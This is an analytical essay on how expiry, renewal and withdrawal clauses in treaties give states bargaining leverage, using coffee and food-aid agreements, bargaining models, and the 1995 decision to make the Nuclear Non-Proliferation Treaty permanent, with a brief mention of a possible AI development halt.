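# Expiry and renewal clauses as a source of leverage in international agreements

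## What is an expiry clause, and why do states agree to one?

An expiry clause is a provision that ends an international agreement or mandate on a set date unless the parties renew it. Commodity agreements, arms control treaties and peacekeeping mandates often run for a fixed number of months or years in this way. If renewal needs the consent of a particular state, that state can ask for something in exchange, so the expiry date gives it leverage.

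Expiry dates can lead to very different outcomes. In 1995, after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, had been in force for its first 25 years, its parties made it permanent. From 2014 the UN Security Council authorised cross-border aid to Syria for short periods at a time, and Russia used its veto at successive renewals to shrink the mandate and, in 2023, to end it. The drafters of an AI halt, meaning an international agreement to stop or cap the development of more capable frontier AI systems, would also have to decide whether the agreement should have an end date.

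Negotiators usually put expiry dates in agreements on purpose, and their reasons matter when deciding whether to advise them to stop.

### The forms of duration

Duration clauses differ mainly in their default outcome, that is, in what happens if the parties decide nothing.

An agreement with a plain fixed term lapses when the term ends. American food aid agreements in the Cold War worked this way. A 1954 law let Washington sell surplus farm produce to poorer countries through bilateral agreements, and Congress at first intended the scheme to last only three years. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos traces four such agreements with Taiwan over about a decade. When one ran out, the two governments wrote another. Cotton stayed on the list throughout, tobacco and inedible tallow dropped out of some of the later agreements, and the total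 value rose, fell and rose again.

Some fixed terms can be renewed by agreement. New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, had an initial term of ten years and allowed the two governments to agree on up to five more, which they did in 2021. Without that agreement the treaty would have lapsed, so either government could have let it end in 2021 by not agreeing. Article X of the NPT similarly left the treaty's future to be decided by a conference after 25 years.

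Under tacit renewal, an agreement continues past its expiry date unless a party objects beforehand. The 1950 alliance treaty between China and the Soviet Union was to last thirty years and then renew for five years at a time, unless one side gave notice a year before expiry. China gave notice in 1979, and the alliance ended in 1980. Tacit renewal therefore still lets either party end a treaty between two states, but that party has to act openly and in time.

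An agreement of indefinite duration has no end date, but it commonly has a withdrawal clause that lets one party leave, usually after a notice period. One example is the First Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which lets individuals bring complaints to a UN committee. A state can leave the protocol on three months' notice.

Expiry ends a treaty for every party, so a state that blocks a renewal can take the agreement away from all the others. Withdrawal has a narrower effect. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer, in *Terminating Treaties*, defines withdrawal (also called denunciation) as a unilateral act by which a state ends its own membership. A treaty with many parties normally stays in force for the rest. But a two-party treaty ends when either party leaves, and a few multilateral treaties set a minimum membership. The 1952 Convention on the Political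 Rights of Women, for example, ceases to be in force if departures leave fewer than six parties.

Some treaties have neither an end date nor an exit clause. Article 56 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the rules on making and ending treaties, covers these cases. A party may leave such a treaty only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and it must give twelve months' notice. The wording is a compromise. Helfer recounts that one of the drafters, Sir Humphrey Waldock, wanted to list alliances and trade treaties as open to exit, and boundary settlements, peace treaties and disarmament treaties as continuing indefinitely. The other drafters could not agree on the lists, so "nature" and "intention" stayed undefined. The rule came up in 1997, when North Korea tried to leave the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.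 The UN Human Rights Committee replied that the Covenant allowed no exit. It pointed out that the same negotiators had written an exit clause into the First Optional Protocol, so they had left one out of the Covenant deliberately.

A review clause obliges the parties to meet and assess how an agreement is working. Unlike an expiry clause, it leaves the agreement in force even if the parties fail to agree or one of them disrupts the review. The review can still embarrass a government or lay the groundwork for an amendment.

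### A finite term as insurance

International law presumes that a treaty is indefinite unless it sets a term, so negotiators who want a finite term have to ask for one. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) explains this request as a form of insurance.

Governments negotiating an agreement cannot predict or control everything that will affect it. Prices may collapse, a technology may appear, or one partner's industry may grow while another's shrinks, so an agreement that split the gains acceptably at signing may split them badly ten years later. A government that expects such a change, but doesn't know which way it will go, has reason to refuse a permanent deal even if the deal is good for it today. A finite term limits its losses, because at worst it is left with a poor bargain for a few years before negotiating again. In exchange, it accepts the cost of that negotiation.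 On this argument, states should choose finite terms more often when uncertainty is high and when they dislike risk, and less often when renegotiation is expensive.

A second reason to renegotiate is that the parties sometimes do not know how an agreement will divide the gains until they have lived under it for a while. Renegotiation lets them act on what they have learned. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) develops this reason in a formal model. In the model, if outcomes vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, which Koremenos calls noise, the parties learn little from experience and a short term is worth less to them.

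Koremenos's best example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which gave each exporting country a quota, in order to raise and steady the world price, and asked importing countries to enforce it. The main difficulty was agreeing on each exporter's share, which also determined its voting weight. Brazil and Colombia dominated the trade and wanted to keep their position. Many African producers were expanding fast, and a permanent quota based on 1962 would have limited their growth. Koremenos argues that the dispute over shares would have been intractable without a finite term. With one, an African producer could accept a small quota for a few years, because a small share at a high price was better than a price collapse, and it might get a larger share in the next agreement. Brazil could accept that it might lose some of its share later in return for a large one now. During the term,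 every member did better by keeping to the agreement than by breaking it.

The members changed the shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Between the 1962 and 1983 agreements, Brazil's part of the total export quota fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent, a large transfer for a cartel to survive. In an earlier article on the same case, *Can Cooperation Survive Changes in Bargaining Power?*, Koremenos (2002) concludes more generally that when states expect their relative strength to shift but cannot predict how, a well-chosen duration with renegotiation at the end lets the agreement adjust to the shift.

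The United States, the main importer, had its own reason to want an end date, since it disliked cartels on principle. It joined because it feared that unstable coffee prices would wreck the economies of its Latin American neighbours and push them to the Soviet side in the Cold War. Koremenos thinks it "quite likely" that Washington would have refused an agreement of indefinite duration. This and the claim that the quota fight would have been intractable both seem reasonable, but a single history can't prove them because they are judgements about a negotiation that never took place.

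A short agreement can be a serious commitment, although binding oneself for longer is supposed to make a promise more credible. Julian Nyarko, a legal scholar, argued along these lines that American treaties are more reliable than executive agreements (which a president concludes without the Senate's two-thirds vote) because they stay longer on the official list of treaties in force. Koremenos replies that many agreements leave the list because they expire exactly as the parties planned. She adds that a permanent agreement may demand little of its members. The convention against racial discrimination is of indefinite duration and, on her reading, required little change from the United States, whereas the coffee agreements expired every few years and had the country supporting a cartel. Her argument seems right, but it doesn't address what happens when a serious agreement's term ends and its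 members still need it.

### What the treaty samples show

The statistical support comes from the Continent of International Law, a dataset that Koremenos built. Her working paper of the same name (Koremenos 2009) describes the method. She took lists of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations Treaty Series, where states register their treaties, and put them in random order. She then dropped agreements that failed certain tests, such as those with an international organisation on one side or those too vague for anyone to observe compliance. At least two coders independently read each remaining agreement and answered more than 500 questions about its design. They typically disagreed on about 4 percent of the quantitative questions.

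A separate group, which included Koremenos herself, judged what problem each agreement was meant to solve. They coded uncertainty as high if shocks could substantially change the distribution of gains over time, or if nobody could predict how the agreement would work in practice. They rated uncertainty as high for a 1973 investment treaty between France and Mauritius. Mauritius depended on a single crop, sugar, and the economist James Meade had predicted disaster for the island in 1961, so its government might one day have been desperate enough to seize foreign property.

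In the 2005 test, Koremenos used this random sample to check whether finite terms appear where the insurance theory predicts. She found that they do, with strong support for the hypotheses about uncertainty, risk aversion and cost. The sample has since grown, from 145 agreements in the 2009 paper to 234 in the 2019 one, with dates from 1925 to 2004.

*The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016) reports that the typical agreement has a finite term. Over 80 percent of economic agreements are finite, compared with just over half of environmental ones. The gap fits the theory reasonably well, since the 2009 coding from the same project found high uncertainty in 80 percent of the economic agreements and 48 percent of the environmental ones, though the figures come from different stages of the data.

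The people who judged uncertainty knew the theory and had to reconstruct negotiations from background research, sometimes decades later. Having separate coders record duration reduces the risk of bias a good deal, but it cannot remove hindsight. A larger problem is that a treaty series contains only agreements that states concluded, so the sample can show that finite terms go with uncertainty but not how many of those agreements would have failed without an expiry date. One would want that number before telling negotiators that they cannot do without expiry clauses.

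The theory also leaves out a rival influence on duration, which is the agreements states already have with each other. Copelovitch and Putnam (2014) point out in *Design in Context* that states usually have such agreements, and that if they design them deliberately, a design that has worked should affect the next one. They found that earlier agreements between the same states do help to shape duration. The food-aid deals with Taiwan fit both explanations. Commodity markets are unpredictable, so a short term made sense each time. But by the fourth agreement the two governments also had a working template, and may have reused it without reconsidering the term.

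### Quicker to sign

Another attraction of a finite term seems to be faster negotiation. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, compared how long a random sample of agreements across issue areas took to negotiate. Agreements without a finite term had a bargaining phase twice as long as those that had one or were otherwise short-lived.

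The explanation they were testing goes back to the political scientist James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). Fearon divides cooperation into two stages. States first bargain over which deal to adopt, then enforce it against the temptation to cheat. Scholars had long held that cooperation is easier when states expect to deal with each other far into the future, because a cheat then has more to lose from retaliation. Fearon accepts this for the enforcement stage but shows that a long future makes agreement harder to reach in the bargaining stage. If the terms will bind for a very long time, even slightly better terms are worth a lot, so a government has more reason to hold out for them.

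Suppose a larger quota is worth 1 million dollars a year to an exporter, and the exporter values each year's income at 95 percent of the previous year's. The larger quota is then worth about 4.5 million dollars over a five-year term and 20 million over an agreement with no end. Every exporter in the negotiation therefore has more than four times as much to gain from holding out when the agreement has no end. The difference is smaller if the first deal sets the starting point for the next, because the five-year quota is then worth more than five years of income.

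States choose a treaty's term partly for reasons that also affect how long the talks last, so the doubling should not be read as the effect of adding an expiry clause to a given treaty. A routine sale of cotton between two governments is likely to have a short term and be negotiated quickly, while a human rights convention with dozens of parties is likely to have a long term and take longer to negotiate. The length of the talks may also influence the term. Diplomats who have spent six years on a text will want it to last, and diplomats who need a signature by the summer may settle for a short term because they have no time to argue about a long one. Statistical controls can reduce these problems but not eliminate them, because nobody assigns expiry clauses to treaties at random. Fearon's mechanism makes a causal effect plausible, but the size of that effect is much less certain than the figure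 suggests.

Based on this result, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff suggest that negotiators can include a finite term if they want a shorter bargaining phase, or leave it out and accept the delay if they want a potentially more durable agreement. A finite term does save time, but only in one negotiation. If a permanent agreement takes two years to settle and a five-year agreement takes one, the first renewal will use up the year saved unless it is much easier than the original talks.

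Negotiations at expiry may well be harder than the first ones, because by then the parties have come to rely on the agreement. In the model in Battaglini and Harstad's *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, once countries have invested in green technology, the others can ask more of them at the next negotiation. A long agreement is attractive partly because it delays that negotiation. Coffee exporters were also vulnerable when their quota system lapsed in 1989, after members could not agree on how to continue it. Igami (2015), in *Market Power in International Commodity Trade*, estimates that the agreement had raised the coffee price 75 percent above what it would have been had the exporters competed with one another, which moved about 12 billion dollars a year from consumers to exporting countries. The paper attributes four-fifths of the subsequent fall in price to the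 lapse. In Koremenos's account, the agreement had by then served its purpose for Washington. The expiry date had made the agreement possible in 1962, but it ultimately left countries that lived on coffee dependent on other governments for their income.

Countries receiving food aid needed their agreements renewed every few years. Koremenos observes in a footnote that the United States could promise to continue the relationship, or threaten to end it, to get what it wanted from them on foreign policy.

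## How can a renewal date give one state leverage?

A threat to end food aid works only if the aid agreement lapses unless both governments renew it. The recipient must also need the food more than the donor needs to sell its surplus, and must have no other supplier on similar terms.

An expiry date gives a state leverage if the agreement lapses by default, the other parties need that state's consent to renew it, they would lose more from a lapse than it would, and they have no good substitute.

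### A worked example

Suppose that renewing an agreement is worth 10 to state A and 2 to state R, that both must agree, and that each gets nothing if it lapses. Renewal then creates 12 to share. If they split this equally, each ends up with 6, so A gives R something worth 4, such as money, a vote or a change of policy. R gets this concession even though it also wants the renewal, because A wants the renewal more.

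Under an equal split, the payment is always half the difference between what A and R would lose from a lapse. If A would lose 10 and R would gain 2, the difference is 12 and A pays 6. R keeps only 4 of this after subtracting the 2 it gives up by renewing, so disliking the measure does not make it better off. But R has a reason to exaggerate its dislike. If R would lose 2 from a lapse but persuades A that it would gain 2, it collects 6 and ends up with 8.

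R loses this leverage if the agreement continues by default and ends only when the parties jointly decide to end it. A then gets its 10 without needing R's consent, and R gets no payment. This holds only if R cannot end the agreement alone. Under tacit renewal, for example, R can still threaten to object.

The voting rule matters in a similar way. Suppose a third state, B, is also a party, and any two of the three can renew. If A and B both want to renew, they can do so without R, and R gets nothing. R's vote becomes valuable again if B comes to oppose renewal. If B would agree in return for a concession, A can make B and R compete to ask for less, because it needs only one of them.

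Suppose two states, A and R, split the gains from renewing an agreement equally. If renewal is worth 10 to each, neither pays the other. If it is worth 10 to A and 14 to R, R pays A 2, so each gains 12. A renewal date therefore favours whichever state needs the agreement less at the time, which may not be the state that asked for the expiry date.

Finally, suppose A could make a substitute arrangement without R that is worth 7 to A and nothing to R. A then loses only 3 if the agreement lapses, and the payment to R falls to 0.5. If the substitute is worth 8 to A, R gets no payment, even though A would still prefer the agreement.

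### Bargaining against a default

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal work out how a default affects a bargain when one side can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. They consider a public agency that wants the largest budget it can get and needs a majority of voters to approve it. If the voters refuse, spending falls back to a level that the law fixes in advance. The agency can use that outcome as a threat, and "the worse the status quo, the greater this threat." Take a voter whose ideal school budget is 10 million dollars and who dislikes overspending and underspending equally. This voter will accept any budget up to 20 million if refusal means no schools at all, but only up to 12 million if refusal means a budget of 8 million.

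One example is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the department can get voters to approve, even though on ordinary cost-benefit reasoning the best size for a new bridge does not depend on the old one's condition.

Romer and Rosenthal also applied the model to expiry dates. In the late 1970s Congress was considering bills to cut waste by making federal programmes justify their budgets from zero at least every five years. Romer and Rosenthal suspected that the bills could have the opposite effect on programmes that a majority badly wanted to keep, because an agency could make an overworked committee choose between its budget and nothing. This was speculation, but a change of law in Oregon later made it possible to test the underlying mechanism. Before 1987, the fallback for many of the state's school districts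 was zero or close to it. From 1987 to 1990 it was at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that the new fallback sharply limited school boards' ability to use it as a threat to win approval for relatively large budgets. This is good evidence that the fallback matters as the model predicts, although school boards are not governments negotiating a treaty.

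In this model, however, whoever makes the proposal has the leverage, and a state with a veto does not always make the proposal. In the worked example, if A could make one final offer just before the expiry date, it could offer R nothing, or even charge it almost 2, and R would still do better to accept. If R could make the final offer, it could ask for almost 10. The payment of 4 is halfway between those extremes. In most international negotiations, nobody has the sole right to make proposals. R can circulate its own draft, or reject one text and wait for the next.

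An approaching renewal date can force the parties to show how far they will go, provided they believe the date will hold. Fearon observes that the deadlines negotiators set for themselves in world trade talks were largely useless for this purpose. The key concessions in the Kennedy Round, settled in 1967, came just before the American government's negotiating authority from Congress ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such a deadline pass three times while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon suggests that the 1990 deadline may have been less credible than the one in 1967 because the law already provided for a two-year extension. An expiry date that the parties routinely extend for a few weeks probably becomes less credible in the same way.

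### Dependence grows after signing

Once states rely on an agreement, a lapse harms them more than it would have at the start. This creates a danger that economists call hold-up, in which one party extracts a concession by withholding consent that others need.

The standard illustration comes from *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian 1978), in which an owner installs a printing press for a publisher at 5,500 dollars a day. That price just covers 4,000 in fixed costs and 1,500 in running costs. Once the press is in place, the owner's best alternative is a second publisher who would pay 3,500. The first publisher can then push the price down to just over 3,500, and the owner will still do better to accept. Without the second publisher, the price could fall to about 2,500, which covers the running costs plus the 1,000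 a day that the press would be worth elsewhere. The owner would never have installed the press at that price. The owner can also put pressure on the publisher, since missing an edition would badly hurt a newspaper with no other printer nearby.

When an agreement expires, a state is free to name new terms because its obligation is ending anyway, whereas the publisher in this story has to break a contract or find an excuse for doing so. Klein and colleagues therefore treat an enforceable long-term contract as one remedy for hold-up but say a short-term one does not solve the problem. Their other remedy, having one firm own both assets, is not available to states.

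Businesses seem to behave as this argument implies. Joskow (1987) examined 277 contracts between coal suppliers and electric utilities and found that the parties made longer commitments and relied less on repeated bargaining when investments specific to their relationship mattered more. For example, a utility that builds a power station beside one mine has good reason not to renegotiate its coal contract every year.

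Governments can be pressed for political concessions as well as money. Carnegie (2014), in *States Held Hostage*, argues that fear of this deters cooperation, because a state may forgo a productive investment that would give another state more power over it. Some of the damage would then be hard to see, because the cooperation never took place. Under an expiring agreement, a cautious state might keep its old arrangements in reserve, which is wasteful while the agreement lasts but reduces what the other side can demand at renewal.

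### Why not settle the price once?

In theory, R could be paid just as much without a renewal date. If A would pay it 4 at each of ten annual renewals, R could ask for 40 at the start for ten years of consent, ignoring the discount for early payment. The same applies to a permanent agreement. If both sides could foresee everything and trust each other to pay, the total would be the same whatever the length of the term.

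One obstacle, as Fearon showed, is that a long future makes the first negotiation harder. His model also explains who wins when both sides hold out. He calls a state more powerful on an issue if it loses less from having no agreement. When neither side knows the other's losses, each can demonstrate its strength only by bearing the cost of delay. In one version, the better deal is worth 1 a year and each state's annual cost of having no agreement lies somewhere between 1 and 2. If *c* is that cost and *r* the rate at which states discount the future, a state holds out for

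(1/*r*) × ln[*c* / (2(*c* − 1))]

years unless the other gives in first. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a state with a cost of 1.2 will wait up to eleven years, one with a cost of 1.5 about four, and one with a cost of 2 concedes immediately. Negotiators who cannot afford such a delay have a reason to accept a short term, even if they expect to face R's demands again later.

Circumstances also change during the term, but that alone does not favour R. Suppose renewal is worth 4 to A one year and 16 the next, and always 2 to R. If they split the gains equally, A pays R 1 and then 7, for a total of 8. R would receive the same total if renewal were worth the average, 10, to A in both years. R comes out ahead if it can collect when A values renewal more without having to pay when R does. That seems quite likely when A is the measure's champion, because a government that has publicly called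 a measure indispensable can hardly threaten to let it lapse, even in a year when R needs it more.

R can also wait for a good time to make its demand. Renewal every six months gives it twenty opportunities in ten years, and it can let most of them pass and act when the other states are distracted, divided or facing an emergency. No state could have known at signing which renewal date that would be, so none could have allowed for it when negotiating the original terms.

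I think the difficulty is practical, because states mostly compensate each other with favours, and a favour has to be available when the bargain is made.

A government cannot know at signing which sanctions it will want lifted or which vote it will need eight years later. A renewal date lets it make the demand when the need arises, through linkage, making consent on one matter depend on a concession on another. Linkage can also give R a larger benefit for the same loss to A. For example, A might lose 4 by dropping a minor sanction, while R gains far more than that.

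A state that expects to grow stronger has a particular interest in short terms. Meyer (2010), in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, argues that such a state gives up a better future bargain whenever it accepts provisions that make an agreement harder to leave. It will therefore often ask for either a larger share now or an easier way out, such as a withdrawal clause or an expiry clause. Suppose R expects renewal to be worth 2 to it for five years and −2 after that. With annual renewals, it can expect a price of 4 a year for the first five years and 6 a year for the next five, or 50 in total. A ten-year deal at today's price would bring only 40, so R should hold out for 5 a year or insist on an expiry date after year five. Unlike the governments in Koremenos's insurance argument, Meyer's rising state has a fair idea which way its position will move, so its partners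 should be warier of granting it an expiry date.

### What limits the threat

R's most obvious problem is that a lapse hurts R too. In the first version of the example, R would lose 2, so if A refuses R's demand, R must either back down or harm itself. A may well refuse because it expects R to back down, particularly if R visibly depends on the agreement.

Retaliation raises R's loss further. Suppose A would answer a lapse with measures that add 5 to R's loss and 3 to its own. A would then lose 13 from a lapse and R would lose 7, and the payment falls from 4 to 3. If the measures add nothing to A's loss, the payment falls to 1.5. R also has to believe the threat, and it may not, because carrying it out after the agreement has lapsed may only add to A's losses.

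Reputation restrains R more slowly. Klein and colleagues point out that firms rely heavily on an unwritten sanction, the loss of future business, against a partner who exploits the other's dependence. States that deal with R on many subjects can likewise leave it out of later agreements or refuse to depend on it again. If R expects this to add 3 to its loss from a lapse, that loss rises to 5 and the payment falls to 2.5. The sanction is weaker against a state that has few future deals to lose, or one whose consent the others will need whatever they think of it. R can also avoid the sanction by keeping each demand small enough that nobody considers it worth a quarrel.

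Ideas of fairness may also restrain R. *Short-term, Long-term, and Continuing Contracts* (Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart, 2015) compares a contract that the parties negotiate afresh with one they renew in good faith, using the old terms as a reference point. In its example, a buyer values a good at 20, the seller's cost is 10 and the price is 15. The buyer's value then rises to 24. Parties who start afresh can argue for any price from 10 to 24, but those who start from the old price argue only over the extra 4, so the new price lies between 15 and 19. Similarly, R has less to claim when diplomats start from the expiring text.

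This restraint can end a relationship that both sides could gain from continuing. If the seller could now earn 11 elsewhere, it needs a price of at least 21 to stay. The buyer could afford that but may regard the demand as coercive and refuse. A government may likewise let an agreement lapse because it resents R's demand, especially when the demand has nothing to do with the agreement.

### Extracting a price or wanting the measure to end

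A state that blocks a renewal may be bargaining, or it may sincerely want the measure to end. In the example, if R gains 2 from renewal, it would rather renew without compensation than let the measure lapse. If R loses 2, it sincerely opposes renewal but will consent for any compensation above 2. If R loses 12, it would need more compensation than A is willing to give, so the measure lapses however skilfully they negotiate. Many real cases probably resemble the second, in which a government dislikes a measure but is willing to trade its consent.

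The government's statements about its motives are weak evidence, because a government that only wants concessions gains by sounding like an opponent of the agreement. Holding out is better evidence of resolve, since the government loses something by doing it, but it doesn't show whether the government wants concessions or wants the agreement to end. Even a lapse proves little by itself, because R may have asked for too much, or A may have refused terms it could have accepted.

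A state's demands can help show whether it objects to the measure itself or is withholding consent to gain something else. A state that asks for something unrelated, such as relief from sanctions, and consents once it gets it was evidently willing to accept the measure. Demands to shorten or narrow the measure are harder to interpret, because they could come from an opponent settling for a partial concession or from a state that wants the next renewal to come sooner. The other states can learn more by meeting the stated objection in full. A sincere objector should then consent, while a state seeking other concessions is likely to find a new objection.

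Timing can also help show whether a state sincerely opposes a measure or wants concessions for renewing it. Sincere opposition should follow the measure's effects on the state, and should have been visible before the state had a veto to trade. If the state is seeking concessions, its demands should rise when a lapse would hurt the others most. If it spends money or goodwill to undermine the measure even where it has no power to block it, it probably wants the measure gone. Internal records could settle many cases, but governments tend to release them decades later, if at all.

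The effect of removing R's veto over renewal depends on why R threatens to use it. If R only wanted something in return for its consent, it loses that but still benefits from the agreement. If R sincerely opposes the measure, it must keep bearing a burden it had accepted only for the original term, and it will probably look for another way out or refuse to sign in the first place.

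## Why was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made permanent in 1995?

In 1995, a majority of the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide how long to extend it. No single state could block the renewal, so the renewal date gave leverage only to a group of states large enough to deny the others a majority.

### The bargain and its 25-year term

The treaty has two classes of member. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may possess nuclear weapons but must negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All the other parties renounce nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify their compliance, and in return have a right to civilian nuclear technology. Many of them wanted a way to press for disarmament because it has no deadline, while their own obligations apply from the day they join.

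In the 1960s both superpowers asked for a treaty of indefinite duration, but they had to back down because states such as Switzerland, Italy and West Germany objected (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, *A subtle call to greatness*, 2025). The Swiss government wrote in November 1967 that states without nuclear weapons could not take responsibility for "tying their hands indefinitely" unless the nuclear powers were moving towards disarmament. This reasoning is close to the insurance Koremenos describes. According to Craig and colleagues, the negotiators also meant the end date to give the non-nuclear-weapon states something to bargain with.

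Article X.2 required the parties to hold a conference twenty-five years after the treaty entered into force in March 1970. There they had to choose between extending it indefinitely, for one more fixed period, or for a succession of fixed periods. The choice needed a majority of all the parties, not just of those attending.

By April 1995 there were 178 parties, and an option needed the support of a majority of all of them, or 90. An absence therefore had the same effect as a vote against. Only 84 of the 140 parties had attended the 1990 review conference, where the same rule would have required 71 of those 84 to agree. American officials therefore proposed holding the 1995 conference in New York instead of Geneva, since more small states have missions there. 175 parties attended.

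### What each option would have left for later

Extending the treaty indefinitely would permanently end bargaining over its renewal. If it had been extended for a single fixed period, it would probably have expired when that period ended, because Article X.2 provides for only one extension conference. Venezuela proposed extending the treaty for 25 years and then holding another extension conference, but faced the objection that the treaty did not explicitly authorize this.

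Only successive periods would have brought the question back repeatedly, and even then the leverage depended on the default outcome. George Bunn and Charles Van Doren, two American experts on the treaty, explored 25-year periods that would follow one another automatically unless a majority voted to stop. This tacit renewal would have been very hard to block, because 90 of the 178 parties would have had to vote against a treaty that most of them valued. The alternative was to require a majority in favour before each new period. Supporters would then have needed 90 votes every time, and any 89 states could have stopped them by voting no or not attending. Under that rule, a bloc the size of the Non-Aligned Movement, a loose group of more than 100 mostly developing countries, could have asked for substantial concessions in return for its votes.

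Governments also disagreed about what would happen if the 1995 conference reached no agreement. Thomas Graham, who went on to lead the American campaign for extension, argued in 1989 that the treaty would stay in force until the parties decided otherwise. Other analysts feared that a "hung conference" would throw the treaty's validity into doubt. Article X.2 does not settle the question, but it somewhat supports Graham's reading because it lists ways of extending the treaty and no way of ending it. If Graham was right, a deadlock would have given Washington roughly what it wanted, and states that held out would have had very little to threaten it with.

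### Stability against leverage

President Bill Clinton argued for the United States in a speech on 1 March 1995 that failing to make the treaty permanent "could open the door to a world of nuclear trouble", because hostile states would find it easier to get nuclear weapons and countries that had renounced them would reconsider. Russia, Britain and France also campaigned to make it permanent, while China asked only for a "smooth" extension.

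Italy and Switzerland, two of the states that had once resisted permanence, accepted it in 1995. Both had wanted a time limit as protection against an uncertain future and now saw less need for it. Italy told the conference that it had wanted the 25-year limit in the 1960s, when the main danger was the arms race between the superpowers, but that the danger now was the spread of weapons to more states and perhaps to terrorists. Switzerland said that it expected treaties banning nuclear tests and the production of bomb material to be in force by 2000.

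Many non-aligned governments had drawn the opposite lesson from the same 25 years. By some estimates there were more nuclear weapons in the world in 1995 than when the treaty took effect. Indonesia warned that permanence would permanently divide the world into "nuclear haves and have-nots". Dhanapala and Rydell (2005) set out the underlying argument about leverage in *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT*. If a future extension might fail, the nuclear-weapon states would have a substantial incentive to keep their promises in the meantime. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the conference, shared this view and writes that he personally preferred automatic 25-year periods. That was the weaker of the two rolling schemes, because those who wanted the treaty to end would have had to find a majority.

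The non-aligned states never agreed on a counter-proposal. Indonesia, Iran, Myanmar, Papua New Guinea and Thailand favoured rolling periods, Nigeria wanted one fixed term, and Mexico came to support indefinite extension accompanied by a list of disarmament goals. A state without nuclear weapons gains from the treaty largely because its neighbours have renounced them too. If the non-aligned states had carried out their threat to punish the nuclear powers by letting the treaty lapse, they would also have exposed themselves to the danger they had joined to avoid.

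### South Africa's change of course

South Africa had built a small nuclear arsenal, dismantled it, and joined the treaty in 1991. After the end of apartheid it was also a new and prestigious member of the Non-Aligned Movement, so other developing countries watched what it would do. Jean du Preez, then the official responsible for the treaty in the South African foreign ministry, writes in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (2026) that the chair of a preparatory meeting asked South Africa in September 1994 for a legal analysis of the extension options. Peter Goosen, the ministry's chief nuclear negotiator, presented the analysis in January 1995. Its options included an endless succession of periods, each of which would begin only after a positive vote.

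Many delegates took this for South African policy, and Dhanapala and Rydell still describe it as a South African proposal. According to du Preez, the government had not yet considered the matter. On 27 February he recommended the scheme, with 15-year periods, to the foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, and advised keeping it quiet so that South Africa could later act as mediator. Nzo never formally approved it.

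South Africa's government settled its position at a meeting in Pretoria on 1 and 2 April, about two weeks before the conference. Nzo wanted a limited extension, and his adviser, Abdul Minty, argued for a single fixed period. The deputy president, Thabo Mbeki, overruled them, saying that the treaty was too important to put at risk and that freedom from nuclear annihilation was comparable to a basic human right. South Africa would support indefinite extension without conditions, but would ask the parties to adopt a set of principles with moral weight. Goosen and du Preez drafted the principles overnight. On 19 April Nzo announced the policy in New York, calling the principles a "yardstick" for measuring what every party had done, and proposed a stronger process for reviewing the treaty. This recurring scrutiny replaced the recurring vote in South Africa's earlier scheme.

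It is hard to say whether Washington brought this about. In February Clinton and the retired general Colin Powell had both written to President Nelson Mandela asking for support. Du Preez says that the letters had no direct influence on South Africa's position and that neither South African nor American colleagues knew of any evidence that pressure had swayed Mbeki. But he also says that the letters prompted the Pretoria meeting, so they influenced at least who took the decision and when. Craig and colleagues point out that South Africa badly needed foreign investment and development aid, and they quote a South African delegate who asked in 1995, "How do you avoid the impression that you caved in?" Du Preez was in the room and kept the papers, so his account of what Mbeki said deserves weight, but it can't show what else Mbeki had in mind.

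Diplomats also disagree about who thought of the principles. *Extending the NPT?* (Onderco and Nuti 2020) records a March 2018 meeting in Rotterdam at which the Canadian diplomat Sven Jurschewsky traced the principles to talks with Goosen in an English manor house. He said the two of them had completed a joint draft the day before the 1995 conference. Minty replied that the officials had no authority to hold such talks and that the idea came from an internal debate in South Africa. Both accounts may be partly right, since Goosen could easily have brought ideas from those talks to Pretoria.

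### Collecting a majority

The conference opened on 17 April. In the general debate, 116 parties spoke. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, counted 35 that called for indefinite and unconditional extension and 44 more that supported indefinite extension but did not use the word "unconditional". The total of 79 was eleven short of a majority. A survey by two advocacy groups, cited by du Preez, put support for unconditional permanence at between 63 and 73. Non-aligned ministers met in Bandung, Indonesia, from 25 to 27 April but could not agree to back extension by 25-year periods, because South Africa and Benin led a group that wanted permanence. Each non-aligned state was then free to decide for itself.

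Canadian diplomats went from delegation to delegation collecting signatures for a draft decision that would extend the treaty indefinitely and without conditions. They submitted it on 5 May with 104 signatures, or 103 by du Preez's count. Mexico submitted a rival draft that combined indefinite extension with disarmament goals. Indonesia and ten other states submitted another that would extend the treaty for 25-year periods, renewed automatically unless a majority objected.

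Western governments and Russia had planned the signatures on Canada's list to commit states before any vote. Early commitment mattered because the delegations had not settled whether the vote would be secret. The non-aligned group wanted a secret ballot to protect its members from pressure, and the Western and Eastern groups wanted an open one. With a secret ballot, a government could sign the list to please the United States and then vote for something else.

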